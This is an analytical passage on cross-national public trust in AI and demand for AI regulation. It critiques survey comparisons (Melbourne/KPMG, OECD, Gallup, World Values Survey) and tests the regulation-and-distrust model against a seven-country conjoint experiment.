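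Romania shows how large the distortion could be. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 17.8% of Romanians aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, against 48.4% of Danes. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes said they used AI at least every few months. That survey's figures should be somewhat higher because it asked about all kinds of AI, but the Danish figure is only about 9 points higher, while the Romanian figure is 44 points higher. A more likely explanation for the larger Romanian gap is that the Romanian panel contains few people who don't use AI. Degree holders make up 56% of the panel, compared with 45% in Denmark. In Eurostat's data, 43% of highly educated Romanians aged 25 to 64 had used generative AI, against 3% of those with little education.

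A survey with too many graduates can overstate trust in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a country's graduates and 40% of everyone else trust AI. If graduates make up 20% of the population, the national figure is 46%. If they make up 56% of the survey panel, the survey figure will be 57%. That 11-point error is more than half the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies.

Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for age and education, which partly addresses this problem. The adjustment compares, say, a young Romanian graduate with a young Danish one. But it can't capture the opinions of farm workers who never joined a panel, and those who did join are probably more at home with technology than their neighbours. There may well be a real gap, but it is hard to say how much of it would remain in samples representative of whole populations.

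### The case for substitution

The most direct evidence for substitution comes from *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), which compared trust between people with trust in AI across the 38 countries that appear in both the World Values Survey and the Melbourne/KPMG survey. Countries with less trust between people tended to trust AI more (correlation −0.346, p = 0.033). The paper concludes that AI can compensate for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy.

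A few extreme countries don't seem to explain the negative correlation. Using only the countries' ranks gave a slightly stronger correlation of −0.406. A Theil–Sen regression, which uses the median slope between pairs of countries and so largely ignores outliers, also gave a negative relationship.

The relationship is weak, however. A linear relationship accounts for only about 12% of the variation between countries in trust in AI (the square of the correlation, 0.346²). The rest comes from other causes or measurement error.

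The size of the correlation is also very uncertain. With 38 countries, Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.60 to −0.03 for the correlation of −0.346, so the data fit anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to almost none. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats countries as independent cases, whereas neighbours such as Norway and Sweden resemble one another.

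The two surveys also cover different groups of people. The World Values Survey tries to represent a country's whole adult population, whereas the Melbourne/KPMG survey represents its online panel. In a poor country, the correlation may therefore pair a farm worker's distrust of strangers with a software developer's trust in AI, even though neither of them is substituting trust in AI for trust in people.

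The correlation also doesn't support the researchers' conclusion about institutions, because it is based on trust between people, which is only weakly related to confidence in government across countries.

### Democracy and what it stands in for

If countries that trust AI more also differ in wealth, education and politics, the correlation may have little to do with trust between people. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) examined politics by comparing the Melbourne/KPMG averages for all 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. More democratic countries trusted AI less. The paper then accounted for other characteristics of each country to see how much of the relationship remained. The figures below give the change in trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point on the Democracy Index.

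| What the model includes | Change in trust in AI per point of democracy | Variation between countries explained |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy only | −0.179 | 47% |
| Democracy, plus age, sex, education and income per head | −0.093 | 66% |
| Democracy, plus AI knowledge, confidence in using AI and AI training | −0.051 | 83% |
| All of these | −0.044 | 85% |

With democracy alone in the model, a country five points higher on the democracy index is about 0.9 points lower on trust in AI. When the model includes all the other variables, the difference is about 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 47 countries. But acceptance of AI and belief in its trustworthiness remain lower in more democratic countries even after all the adjustments.

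Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions from their governments may mind opaque decisions from machines less. This differs from substitution because such people would accept AI without expecting it to be better than officials. The country averages fit either explanation.

The adjustments may also have removed too much. The measures of AI knowledge and confidence come from the same questionnaire as trust in AI, so if people in one country tend to choose high numbers on any scale, they will score high on all of them. And if living in a less democratic country did lead people to take up AI, controlling for their familiarity with it would hide part of democracy's effect. The final model also has eleven explanatory variables, which is a lot for 47 countries. The safest conclusion is that at least half the original relationship reflects other differences between countries,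 such as age, education and income.

The same problem affects the 38-country correlation. Democracy alone explains 47% of the variation in trust in AI, which means a correlation of about −0.69. If trust between people had a correlation of 0.5 with democracy, multiplying the two would give −0.345, almost exactly the correlation that the substitution researchers found. Trust between people would then have almost no relationship with trust in AI among countries at the same level of democracy. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, given the 0.70 that Lin and Gelfand found for the quality of institutions. But the two studies cover different sets of countries, so this shows only that democracy could account for the whole result.

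### Trusting people in distrustful countries

The OECD's 2025 survey of trust in public institutions offers a more useful comparison because it covers both individuals and countries. Respondents rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes: more tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human oversight, transparency, and fair treatment. On average across member countries, 35% of people weren't confident about any of the six, while 22% were confident about five or six. More people were confident about tailored services (43%) than about fair treatment (35%) or the protection of their personal information (32%).

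People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, as trust transfer predicts. But the OECD found that countries with high trust in public institutions were not necessarily more optimistic. Norway and Iceland were among the most sceptical countries, while South Korea and Switzerland were among the most positive. Both results can be true because the first compares individuals and the second compares countries.

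| | Trust the civil service | Of these, trust AI | Distrust the civil service | Of these, trust AI | Trust AI in the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvia | 70 people | 28 (40%) | 30 people | 6 (20%) | 34% |
| Corvenia | 20 people | 14 (70%) | 80 people | 36 (45%) | 50% |

Among both Halvians and Corvenians, people who trust the civil service are more likely to trust AI than people who don't. Yet Halvians overall trust their civil service far more than Corvenians do and trust AI less. These national totals don't show that distrust of officials makes people turn to AI. They differ from the pattern within each country because Corvenians are more likely than Halvians to trust AI whether or not they trust the civil service, which may be due to their being younger.

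The mistake of inferring how individuals behave from a pattern among country averages is called the ecological fallacy. A Corvenian minister who relied on the totals might expect a more trustworthy civil service to make her citizens warier of AI. But such a civil service would make them less wary if trust affects people in the way the table suggests. If Corvenia had 70 trusting people, as Halvia does, it would have 62 or 63 people who trust AI rather than 50.

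In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes are more likely to trust AI, but people in richer countries are less likely to. The lower trust in richer countries therefore doesn't mean that having more money makes a person suspicious of AI.

Substitution could still work at the level of a whole country, even though trusting individuals like AI more. If Corvenia's officials are so corrupt that everybody wants machines to replace them, even the few people who still trust them may be keener on AI than the average Halvian. This would produce the same table. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to rule out age, income and other differences between the countries, or ask people directly whether they would prefer a machine to an official.

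In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found a pattern among individuals similar to the OECD's. People who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. This trust depends partly on politics. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Opinions that follow party lines may well change with the next election.

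### Denmark and Romania

Denmark and Romania are the closest real equivalents of Halvia and Corvenia. Lucau and colleagues brought together several surveys that asked the same questions in both countries.

| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national government (2026) | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust parliament (2026) | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system (2026) | 90% | 45% |
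| Willing to trust AI (2024–25) | 41% | 45% |
| Think current AI laws and safeguards are adequate (2024–25) | 36% | 47% |
| Have confidence in the government to use AI in the public interest (2024–25) | About 71% | About 43% |
| Have a positive view of robots and AI at work (2024) | 86% | 55% |

Danes trust their institutions far more than Romanians do, but they are no more willing to trust AI. Romania's 4-point lead in willingness to trust AI is too small to mean much with about 1,000 respondents in each country, especially since the Romanian panel has more graduates. Still, if institutional trust carried over fully to AI in general, Danes should be much more willing to trust it than Romanians are.

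Danes are, however, much more confident than Romanians that their government will use AI in the public interest, and this gap is close to the gap in general trust in government. People's trust in an institution seems to extend to the AI it runs, but not to the chatbots on their phones. This is plausible, because neither government made those chatbots.

It is less clear why Romanians, who have little faith in their parliament, are more satisfied than Danes with the laws on AI. The EU writes much of that law, so some Romanians may be thinking of the EU rather than their own government. Others may know little about AI law and assume it exists. Danes may expect a lot from regulation and find the current rules disappointing, in which case their lower score would result from their trust in institutions rather than a lack of it.

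The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on any one question. In the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, Danes are 31 points more positive than Romanians about robots and AI at work. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, however, Romanians appear to trust AI slightly more.

If substitution is the explanation, a lack of trust in other people should matter too, but the data on this are poor. In Eurostat's 2025 figures, Romanians rated their trust in others at 7.5 out of 10 and Danes at 5.7, which contradicts nearly everything else researchers have found about the two countries. The Danish average fell from 8.3 in 2013 to 5.5 in 2018, and Eurostat marks a break in the series, so Lucau and colleagues sensibly don't rank the countries on this measure.

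### Why Norway looks both favourable and sceptical

Norway and Latvia are among the advanced economies where Gillespie and colleagues found comparatively high trust in AI. But in the OECD survey, they are also among the countries where over 40% of people are "very skeptical" about government use of AI.

The surveys covered different things. The Melbourne/KPMG questions are about AI systems in general, including whether a person would rely on their output. The OECD asked whether government agencies would achieve particular results with AI in future. A Norwegian who uses a chatbot every day may still doubt that her welfare office will cut costs with one, or explain clearly when it uses one.

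The comparison groups also differ. Gillespie and colleagues call Norway favourable relative to other advanced economies, where on average only 39% of people trust AI, so a country can compare well in that group without its people being enthusiastic.

Finally, the OECD's labels make people sound more negative than they are. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and only answers of 6 or more counted as confident. The OECD called people "very skeptical" if they weren't confident about any of the six outcomes, even if they answered 5 every time or said they didn't know. For a typical question, about a quarter of respondents were neutral or didn't know, so the label covers many people with no firm opinion. The Norwegian figure therefore doesn't show that two in five Norwegians expect their government to misuse AI.

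This ambiguity matters for whether trust in institutions transfers to AI. Norwegians have unusually high trust in their institutions, but they may be reluctant to extend that trust to AI, which those institutions have hardly begun to use. Waiting for evidence before trusting a new system is close to what Onora O'Neill recommends.

### Optimism about science in 24 countries

Flanders and Nungsari used provisional data from the World Values Survey's eighth wave, which covers 40,960 people in 24 countries. It asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, whereas the Melbourne/KPMG survey asked whether people would rely on AI. Among the 33,803 people who chose good or bad, 57% said it was good.

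The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict people's views of AI from their answers to other questions. The best predictor, by a wide margin, was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. The researchers also built a separate model for each country and repeated it with ten different divisions of the data. The question about science was by far the most consistent predictor, ranking among the top ten at least once in all 24 countries and in at least half of the repetitions in 20 of them.

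The model is only moderately accurate. Given one person who thinks AI is good for humanity and one who thinks it is bad, it correctly identifies which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, the figure is still about 75%, because many other answers contain similar information. People who like technology unsurprisingly tend to like AI, but comparisons of trust between countries are likely to leave out attitudes to technology. If people in Nigeria are more hopeful about technology than people in the Netherlands, they may trust AI more for that reason alone.

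Flanders and Nungsari also measured trust in institutions by combining people's confidence in institutions with their belief that institutions are honest and elections fair. They compared people within the same country, which avoids the ecological fallacy. In two groups that together contain 20 of the 24 countries, people who thought better of their institutions were more likely to think AI good for humanity, even after the researchers controlled for optimism about science, education, income and other values. In the main model, people who thought others trustworthy were also more likely to view AI favourably, which is the opposite of what substitution predicts.

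Trust wasn't always associated with a more favourable view of AI. After the model accounted for other factors, people with more confidence in the government than their compatriots could be more likely to view AI unfavourably. And when the researchers sorted people into eleven types by their values, the type most favourable to AI was secular individualists with rather little confidence in institutions, 62% of whom thought AI was good for humanity. The figure was 56% among those who trust institutions and join many associations. Substitution might produce this sort of pattern, but the two types differ in many ways besides trust. The survey didn't ask whether people wanted AI to replace any institution, so Flanders and Nungsari conclude that they can't identify either mechanism.

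Their figures also cast doubt on how general the lead of emerging economies is. The favourable share was 66% in a group of four religious and traditional countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), 57% in a group of ten other emerging economies, and 61% in a group of nine advanced economies and Thailand. If each country counts equally, the fourteen emerging economies in the first two groups average about 60%, so they have no lead. The question is different from the one in the Melbourne/KPMG survey, and someone can think AI is good for humanity without relying on it, but the change of sample probably affects the results too.

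Even a survey of the whole population has a related difficulty, because not everybody has heard of AI. About 12% of respondents in the eighth wave said they hadn't, many of them in countries such as Indonesia and Egypt. The high favourable share in the religious and traditional group therefore excludes many people who might have been indifferent or hostile.

### Gallup's 2026 survey

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents the most recent large comparison, which the polling company Gallup carried out with Microsoft. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), and plans to cover 140. India, Australia and Malaysia are not among the first 37.

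In the median country, 36% of respondents strongly trusted AI to give accurate information. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the share exceeded half only in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. These countries have little in common in wealth or political system. Respondents were generally much less likely to trust AI's accuracy than to believe in its benefits. In 25 countries, most people aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

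Worry about AI was highest in rich Western countries. Among Americans who knew of AI, 74% were worried, as were 67% of the Dutch, 64% of Canadians, 63% of Britons and 61% of New Zealanders. Many people in the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand also trust strangers, so these figures are consistent with the negative correlation in the 38-country study. Gallup calls the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in these countries also use AI more. In the seven rich Western countries, 29% used it every day, compared with 17% in the other 30.

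Worry differs from distrust, though, and the paradox mostly disappears within countries. In the United States, 68% of daily AI users were worried, compared with 80% of people who used it less often and 74% of those who never did. Trust rose steeply with use, with 45% of daily users strongly trusting AI's accuracy, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of less frequent users and 8% of people who had never used it.

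Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that the survey can't show whether people come to trust AI by using it or use it because they already trust it. He also pointed out that it measures only whether people trust AI to be accurate, not whether they think it is safe, fair or respectful of their privacy. A standard for trustworthy AI is meant to ensure safety, fairness and privacy too. Someone might trust a chatbot's medical answers and still object to it storing their questions.

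Differences in awareness again make countries hard to compare. In Singapore, 96% of adults knew about AI tools and 79% had tried one. In Malawi the figures were 12% and 3%, so any result for people who know about AI describes a small minority of Malawians. Lau and Nugroho acknowledge in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question easily understood in one country could confuse people in another.

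### Which hypothesis survives

The evidence for trust transfer is strongest at the level of individuals. People who trust their government, or who believe it can regulate AI, tend to be more positive about AI than others in their country. The effect seems to depend a good deal on how the institution handles technology. The OECD found that confidence in the government to regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the most important opinion associated with optimism about government AI. Trust in the national government and in the civil service also mattered, but less. This makes sense, since people might trust the civil service to pay their pensions correctly without assuming that it knows how to test an algorithm.

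Trust transfer explains differences between countries poorly. It predicts that Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands should be among the countries that trust AI most, and they aren't consistently so. Substitution explains the differences only slightly better. The 38-country correlation is negative, as substitution predicts, but it is weak and doesn't account for other differences between countries. The OECD also found no reliable relationship among its members between trust in institutions and optimism about government AI. Since most of those members are fairly rich, the negative correlation may largely reflect a contrast between rich and poor countries.

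Age could produce such a correlation even if people's trust in institutions had no effect on their view of AI. In the OECD survey, 24% of people under 30 were very sceptical about government AI, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. Older people also trusted the government slightly more. A country with an old population could therefore have more trust in institutions and less in AI, and many of the high-trust countries in Europe do have old populations.

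Income is harder to deal with because its effects differ between individuals and countries. Within a country, richer people trust AI more, but poorer countries may have more to gain from it. In Oslo, a medical chatbot is an alternative to a good clinic nearby, while parts of rural Nigeria have no doctor. People there may use the chatbot because they lack a doctor rather than because they distrust doctors, even though both can look like substitution. Optimism about technology is the third confounder, and it appears to be the strongest predictor of the three in the Wave 8 data. No study of the 38 or 47 countries has controlled for all three together with trust in people and in institutions, which would be hard with so few countries.

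Differences between countries may explain only a small part of people's attitudes to AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery in 29 countries. Only about 5% to 7% of the variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The national differences aren't trivial, since on a yes/no question that divides people evenly, a 6% share would mean that countries typically differ from the average by about 12 percentage points. But knowing a person's country doesn't help much in predicting her opinion of AI.

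In the same survey, people in the Philippines were the most concerned about AI on all three questions, although both hypotheses predict that they would welcome it. Substitution predicts this because few Filipinos say that most people can be trusted, and trust transfer predicts it because most Filipinos have confidence in their government.

An experiment could separate the hypotheses better than another comparison of countries. Flanders and Nungsari propose describing the same AI system to everyone but varying who uses it, who owns it, and how much human oversight it has. Researchers could also ask participants to choose between the AI and a human official. If trust in institutions transfers to the AI they use, people who trust the courts should rate a court's AI more highly than an identical system from an unknown company. If people use AI as a substitute for institutions they distrust, those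 who distrust the courts should choose the AI over the judge, even when they give it a low score for trust.

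## Whether distrust raises the demand for AI oversight

Someone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to want the state to control them, but it is less clear what she should want if she also distrusts the state. Governments have to adopt and enforce any common AI standard, which will be easier where voters want oversight. According to one economic theory, distrust makes people want more regulation, even from a government they believe to be corrupt. If this holds for AI, demand for a standard would be strongest in the countries where people are least likely to believe its results.

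### The regulation-and-distrust model

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and two colleagues, 2010) offers a theory of why countries where people distrust each other regulate business more heavily, and why people with bad governments want more government.

Everyone in their model becomes either civic or uncivic, which the researchers think of as something people learn from their parents. Each person then either does routine work, which adds nothing to output, or starts a business. A business produces an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and a civic owner's business produces a tiny amount ε more. An uncivic owner's business also harms society, for example through pollution or dangerous products. This harm, e, is greater than 1, so it always outweighs what the business produces.

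Before anyone opens a business, people vote on whether to regulate, which would require an official to approve each new business. Officials come from the same population, so they are as honest as everyone else, and they can't tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. Honest officials refuse everybody because the possible harm is so large, while dishonest officials approve anyone who pays a bribe. Civic applicants won't pay, and uncivic applicants pay if their business would produce more than the bribe costs.

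A dishonest official expects to collect b(1 − b)(1 − α), where b is the bribe and α is the share of civic people. A higher bribe brings in more from each person who pays, but fewer people pay. The official expects to collect the most at b = 1/2, which only the more productive half of the uncivic applicants can afford.

The voters compare society's net output with and without regulation:

- Without regulation: A = 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e
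- With regulation: R = ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − e)

Without regulation, everybody opens a business. The average business produces 1/2, and the uncivic ones do harm worth (1 − α)e in total. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)², and only half of those applicants pay the bribe. Their businesses produce 3/4 on average, and each does harm worth e.

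A and R are equal at a single civic share, α*. People vote for free entry above this threshold and for regulation below it. For example, if e is 2 and ε is negligible, the threshold is about 73%.

| Civic share of the population | Net output with free entry | Net output with regulation | Net output with no private business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0 |
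| About 73% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The vote also affects whether people are better off being civic. With free entry, civic people do better by a small amount, ε. With regulation, uncivic people do better by ⅜(1 − α), because they can bribe their way into business and collect bribes when they serve as officials. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody is civic and there is no regulation, and another in which everybody is uncivic and corrupt officials regulate business. A small change in the number of civic people wouldn't move a society out of either outcome, because those who had changed would do better by changing back.

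People in the uncivic society know that their officials take bribes, but they still prefer regulation because, as Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse". The bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses, which raises net output from −1.50 to −0.63. People would like even stricter control, since stopping private business altogether would raise net output to 0.

Suppose that Corvenia, the invented low-trust country, requires a licence for every AI system. If Corvenia resembles the uncivic society, its voters will support the law even though every licensed company has paid a bribe and does harm. A Corvenian could therefore sensibly vote for licensing and still distrust every licence. A standard needs people to want oversight and to believe its results, and they can want it without believing them.

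The model fits AI only loosely. In it, producers, officials and voters come from one population, so a person who distrusts her neighbours also has reason to distrust the businesses they start. But many AI developers are foreign, and a Corvenian can infer little about engineers in California from her opinion of her neighbours. The model better fits local organisations that use AI, such as banks and employers.

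### Evidence from business rules and the end of socialism

Aghion and colleagues compared trust and regulation in up to 57 countries, using the World Values Survey question about whether most people can be trusted. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in how many official steps it took to open a business, but only 11% of the variation in the strictness of employment law, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with strict rules. Both relationships remained after controls for income per head, education and population, but they did not hold among poor countries alone. Some former socialist countries had little regulation despite widespread distrust, which the researchers attribute to these countries not yet having settled into either stable outcome.

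People in low-trust countries tended to want more regulation. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans thought the government should control wages by law, compared with fewer than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries.

The pattern is much weaker among individuals in the same country. On a 1 to 10 scale of support for the government taking more responsibility for providing for people, those who distrusted others scored 0.16 points higher. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, they were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one. People who distrusted the government were also about 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, a paradox the model tries to explain.

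The end of socialism made it possible to test whether regulation also affects trust. The model predicts that if a low-trust country opens up to private business under corrupt officials, corruption will rise, people will want the old controls back and trust will fall. In the same 2006 survey, 81% of households said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in former socialist countries than in OECD countries. Distrust of civil servants also rose more. But distrust of other people rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance, although the rise was clearer among the young than the old.

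These countries were also going through an economic collapse, which could damage trust by itself. Aghion and colleagues controlled for unemployment, growth and inequality when they studied changing attitudes to regulation, but the collapse may still have affected trust. To prove that distrust causes regulation, they would need a factor that affects regulation only through trust. Legal traditions and religion don't qualify because they plausibly affect regulation directly as well. The researchers therefore describe their evidence as consistent with causation but not proof of it.

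### Whether people trust companies more than the state

Whether people prefer regulation or free markets may depend less on how much they trust strangers than on how much they trust the state and companies, which would hold the power. Pitlik and Kouba (2014) examined this in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, using answers from over 100,000 people in 37 OECD and EU countries. They combined three questions about state ownership, government responsibility and competition into a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means strong support for intervention.

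Trust in strangers alone had no clear relationship with support for intervention. Confidence in major companies mattered much more, with the most confident people scoring 0.09 lower on support than the least confident. Confidence in the state raised support by only 0.02, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from zero.

The link between distrust of strangers and demand for intervention depended slightly on whether people had more confidence in companies or in the state. People with more confidence in companies wanted more intervention if they distrusted strangers, as the model predicts, while people with more confidence in the state wanted less if they distrusted strangers. Even for people at the extremes, the difference was only about 0.05 on the scale.

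This weakens the idea that distrustful people always want more regulation. Pitlik and Kouba also quote the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (one of the four economists behind the 2010 model), who argue that if officials are weak and easy to corrupt, it may be better to tolerate the harm that businesses do than to regulate it. Whether a Corvenian should want AI licensing then depends on how much harm the companies do and how badly the licensing office works.

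Averages may also hide strong disagreement among distrustful people. Pitlik and Rode (2019), in *Radical Distrust*, studied up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention than those who don't. If one distrustful person wants AI banned and another wants no rules, averaging their opinions makes both look moderate.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

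Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which makes respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In an ordinary survey, people can easily say that they want AI to be both safe and innovative. The experiment was run online in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

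Each respondent compared two invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, let either government authorities or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal and rated both from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, three each for AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Because the features varied at random, safety and innovation proposals were otherwise alike on average, so any difference in how often people chose them comes from their purpose.

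People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This gap understates their preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time. They preferred government over firms, and international over national rules, by only 2.9 points each.

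The table shows how strongly people in each country agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, followed by their preferences in percentage points. A minus sign means they preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national rules |
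|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 5.6 | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 4.8 | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 5.4 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

Responses from seven countries show no sign that distrust raises the demand for AI oversight, though seven countries are too few to settle the matter. Few Brazilians trust strangers or their government, but they agreed that AI requires regulation only about as strongly as Germans did, and less strongly than the Chinese and the British.

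Trust in government also did not predict support for regulation among people in the same country. Those with high trust scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is consistent with distrust raising support by at most about 0.03 points. By contrast, seeing AI as a risk raised support by 0.63 points. Older, better-educated and richer people also wanted more regulation, as did those who knew more about AI.

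That analysis held people's perception of AI's risks constant, which could hide an effect of distrust. People who distrust their government tend to see more risk in AI, and people who see more risk want more regulation. But with nothing held constant, the correlation between trust in government and support for regulation was slightly positive (0.06), so distrust doesn't appear to raise demand even indirectly. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents how much they trusted other people but do not report whether this predicted support, so the model's main claim, about trust in strangers, remains untested on AI.

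People's trust seems to influence whom they want to make the rules. Respondents with more trust in their government had a stronger preference for government rules over rules written by firms, and those with more trust in technology companies had a weaker preference. These results resemble what Pitlik and Kouba found for economic policy, but they come from an analysis that wasn't planned in advance.

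About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. In India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, few people with less education took part, so some of those who did counted about 16 or 17 times as much as an average respondent. This makes the figures for India and South Africa uncertain.

### Preferences for state, private or international authority

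For AI at work, Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and South Africans leaned the same way. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people favour alternatives to the state where states are less able to govern complex technology. This is plausible, but employers already make many of the decisions at work, and neither group preferred firms' rules for AI in policing or warfare.

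The Chinese had by far the strongest preference for government over firms. This may reflect real confidence in the state or a habit of giving politically safe answers. Such a habit would matter less for a question about safety and innovation. India falls between Brazil and China, with no clear preference.

China and the United States were the only countries where people didn't prefer international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade, where public opinion reflects a country's competitive position. People in the two leading AI powers may think that international rules would make their country lose an advantage. They may also doubt that the other side would keep its word, but the survey had no question about that.

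Across all seven countries, support for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare (5.0 points) than at work (2.2) or in policing (1.6). That makes sense because a country can regulate its own employers but can't protect itself from foreign weapons by regulating its own army. However, respondents in China, a leading military power, strongly preferred national rules for warfare too.

Of all the combinations of the three features, people would be most likely to choose international safety rules written by governments (about 59%) and least likely to choose national rules that promote innovation and that firms write for themselves (about 41%). Lundgren and Tallberg consider the EU's AI Act close to the most popular combination and current American policy close to the least popular. The experiment doesn't show whether people in the seven countries would welcome EU law, since nobody in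 it saw the Act's contents or the cost of complying with it.

### The Melbourne/KPMG questions on regulation

The Melbourne/KPMG survey covered many more countries but did not make people choose. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 70% of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, while 43% thought current laws were adequate. 87% supported laws against AI-generated misinformation.

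Gillespie and colleagues found that 76% of respondents expected international laws on AI, 71% wanted government and industry to regulate it together, and 69% wanted their national government to regulate it. A clear majority in every country, including China and the United States, supported international law.

This result seems to conflict with the experiment's because the two surveys asked different things. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, people could support every kind of regulation, and in almost every country a majority did. In the experiment, respondents had to give up one feature to get another. A Chinese respondent might welcome an international treaty and still prefer her own government's rules if she had to choose. Diplomats who rely on the 76% figure could therefore overestimate public support for a treaty that overrides national law.

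The answers about current laws don't fit the theory well either. In the model, people in low-trust societies want more control than they have, so they should be the least satisfied with current rules. But people in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced ones to call current safeguards adequate, and Romanians were more satisfied than Danes. The comparison is imperfect because some emerging economies, such as China, have high trust on several measures.

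The survey's online panels may exaggerate this satisfaction in poor countries if they include too many well-off people. Gillespie and colleagues found that 69% of high earners considered current regulation sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. They also found that 54% of high earners thought regulation was necessary, compared with 72% to 75% in the other income groups.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that richer people want more regulation, the opposite of the Melbourne/KPMG result. They compared people in the same country with similar age, education and perceptions of risk, whereas the Melbourne/KPMG percentages compare all high earners with all low earners in 47 countries. Many of those high earners may be young people with AI training in emerging economies, a group that tends to be relaxed about AI. In both surveys, older people want more regulation.

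### Why the theory and the AI surveys disagree

One reason may be that the best evidence for the theory comes from existing rules, while the AI surveys measure what people want. A country can have many business rules because officials profit from enforcing them, even if voters would prefer fewer. Existing AI rules are also too new to have developed alongside public trust over generations, and many were not made in response to a single country's voters. Denmark and Romania, for example, share most of their AI law because both are in the EU.

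Support for AI regulation also depends on what people think of existing or planned rules. In June 2023, a telephone survey asked 1,506 people in Germany whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the EU's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to build a Bayesian network, which models how the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they considered the EU's rules adequate. Someone who believes that strict rules are already in place may see little need for more, and someone who thinks the rules aren't enforced may support or oppose new ones.

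The theory could also be right about countries and wrong about individuals. Everyone in the model has the same information about how honest the population is, so it explains why one society votes for regulation and another doesn't, but not why two neighbours would disagree. Lundgren and Tallberg tested trust in government by comparing people within countries. Their result can't rule out a pattern among countries, because relationships among individuals can differ from relationships among countries.

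Near-universal support for AI regulation is a weaker explanation. It would leave little variation for distrust to explain, and the seven national averages do fall within a narrow range, from 4.8 to 5.6. But individual answers varied a good deal, and the perceived risk of AI made a clear difference to them. An effect of distrust in the government could also have shown up if there were one.

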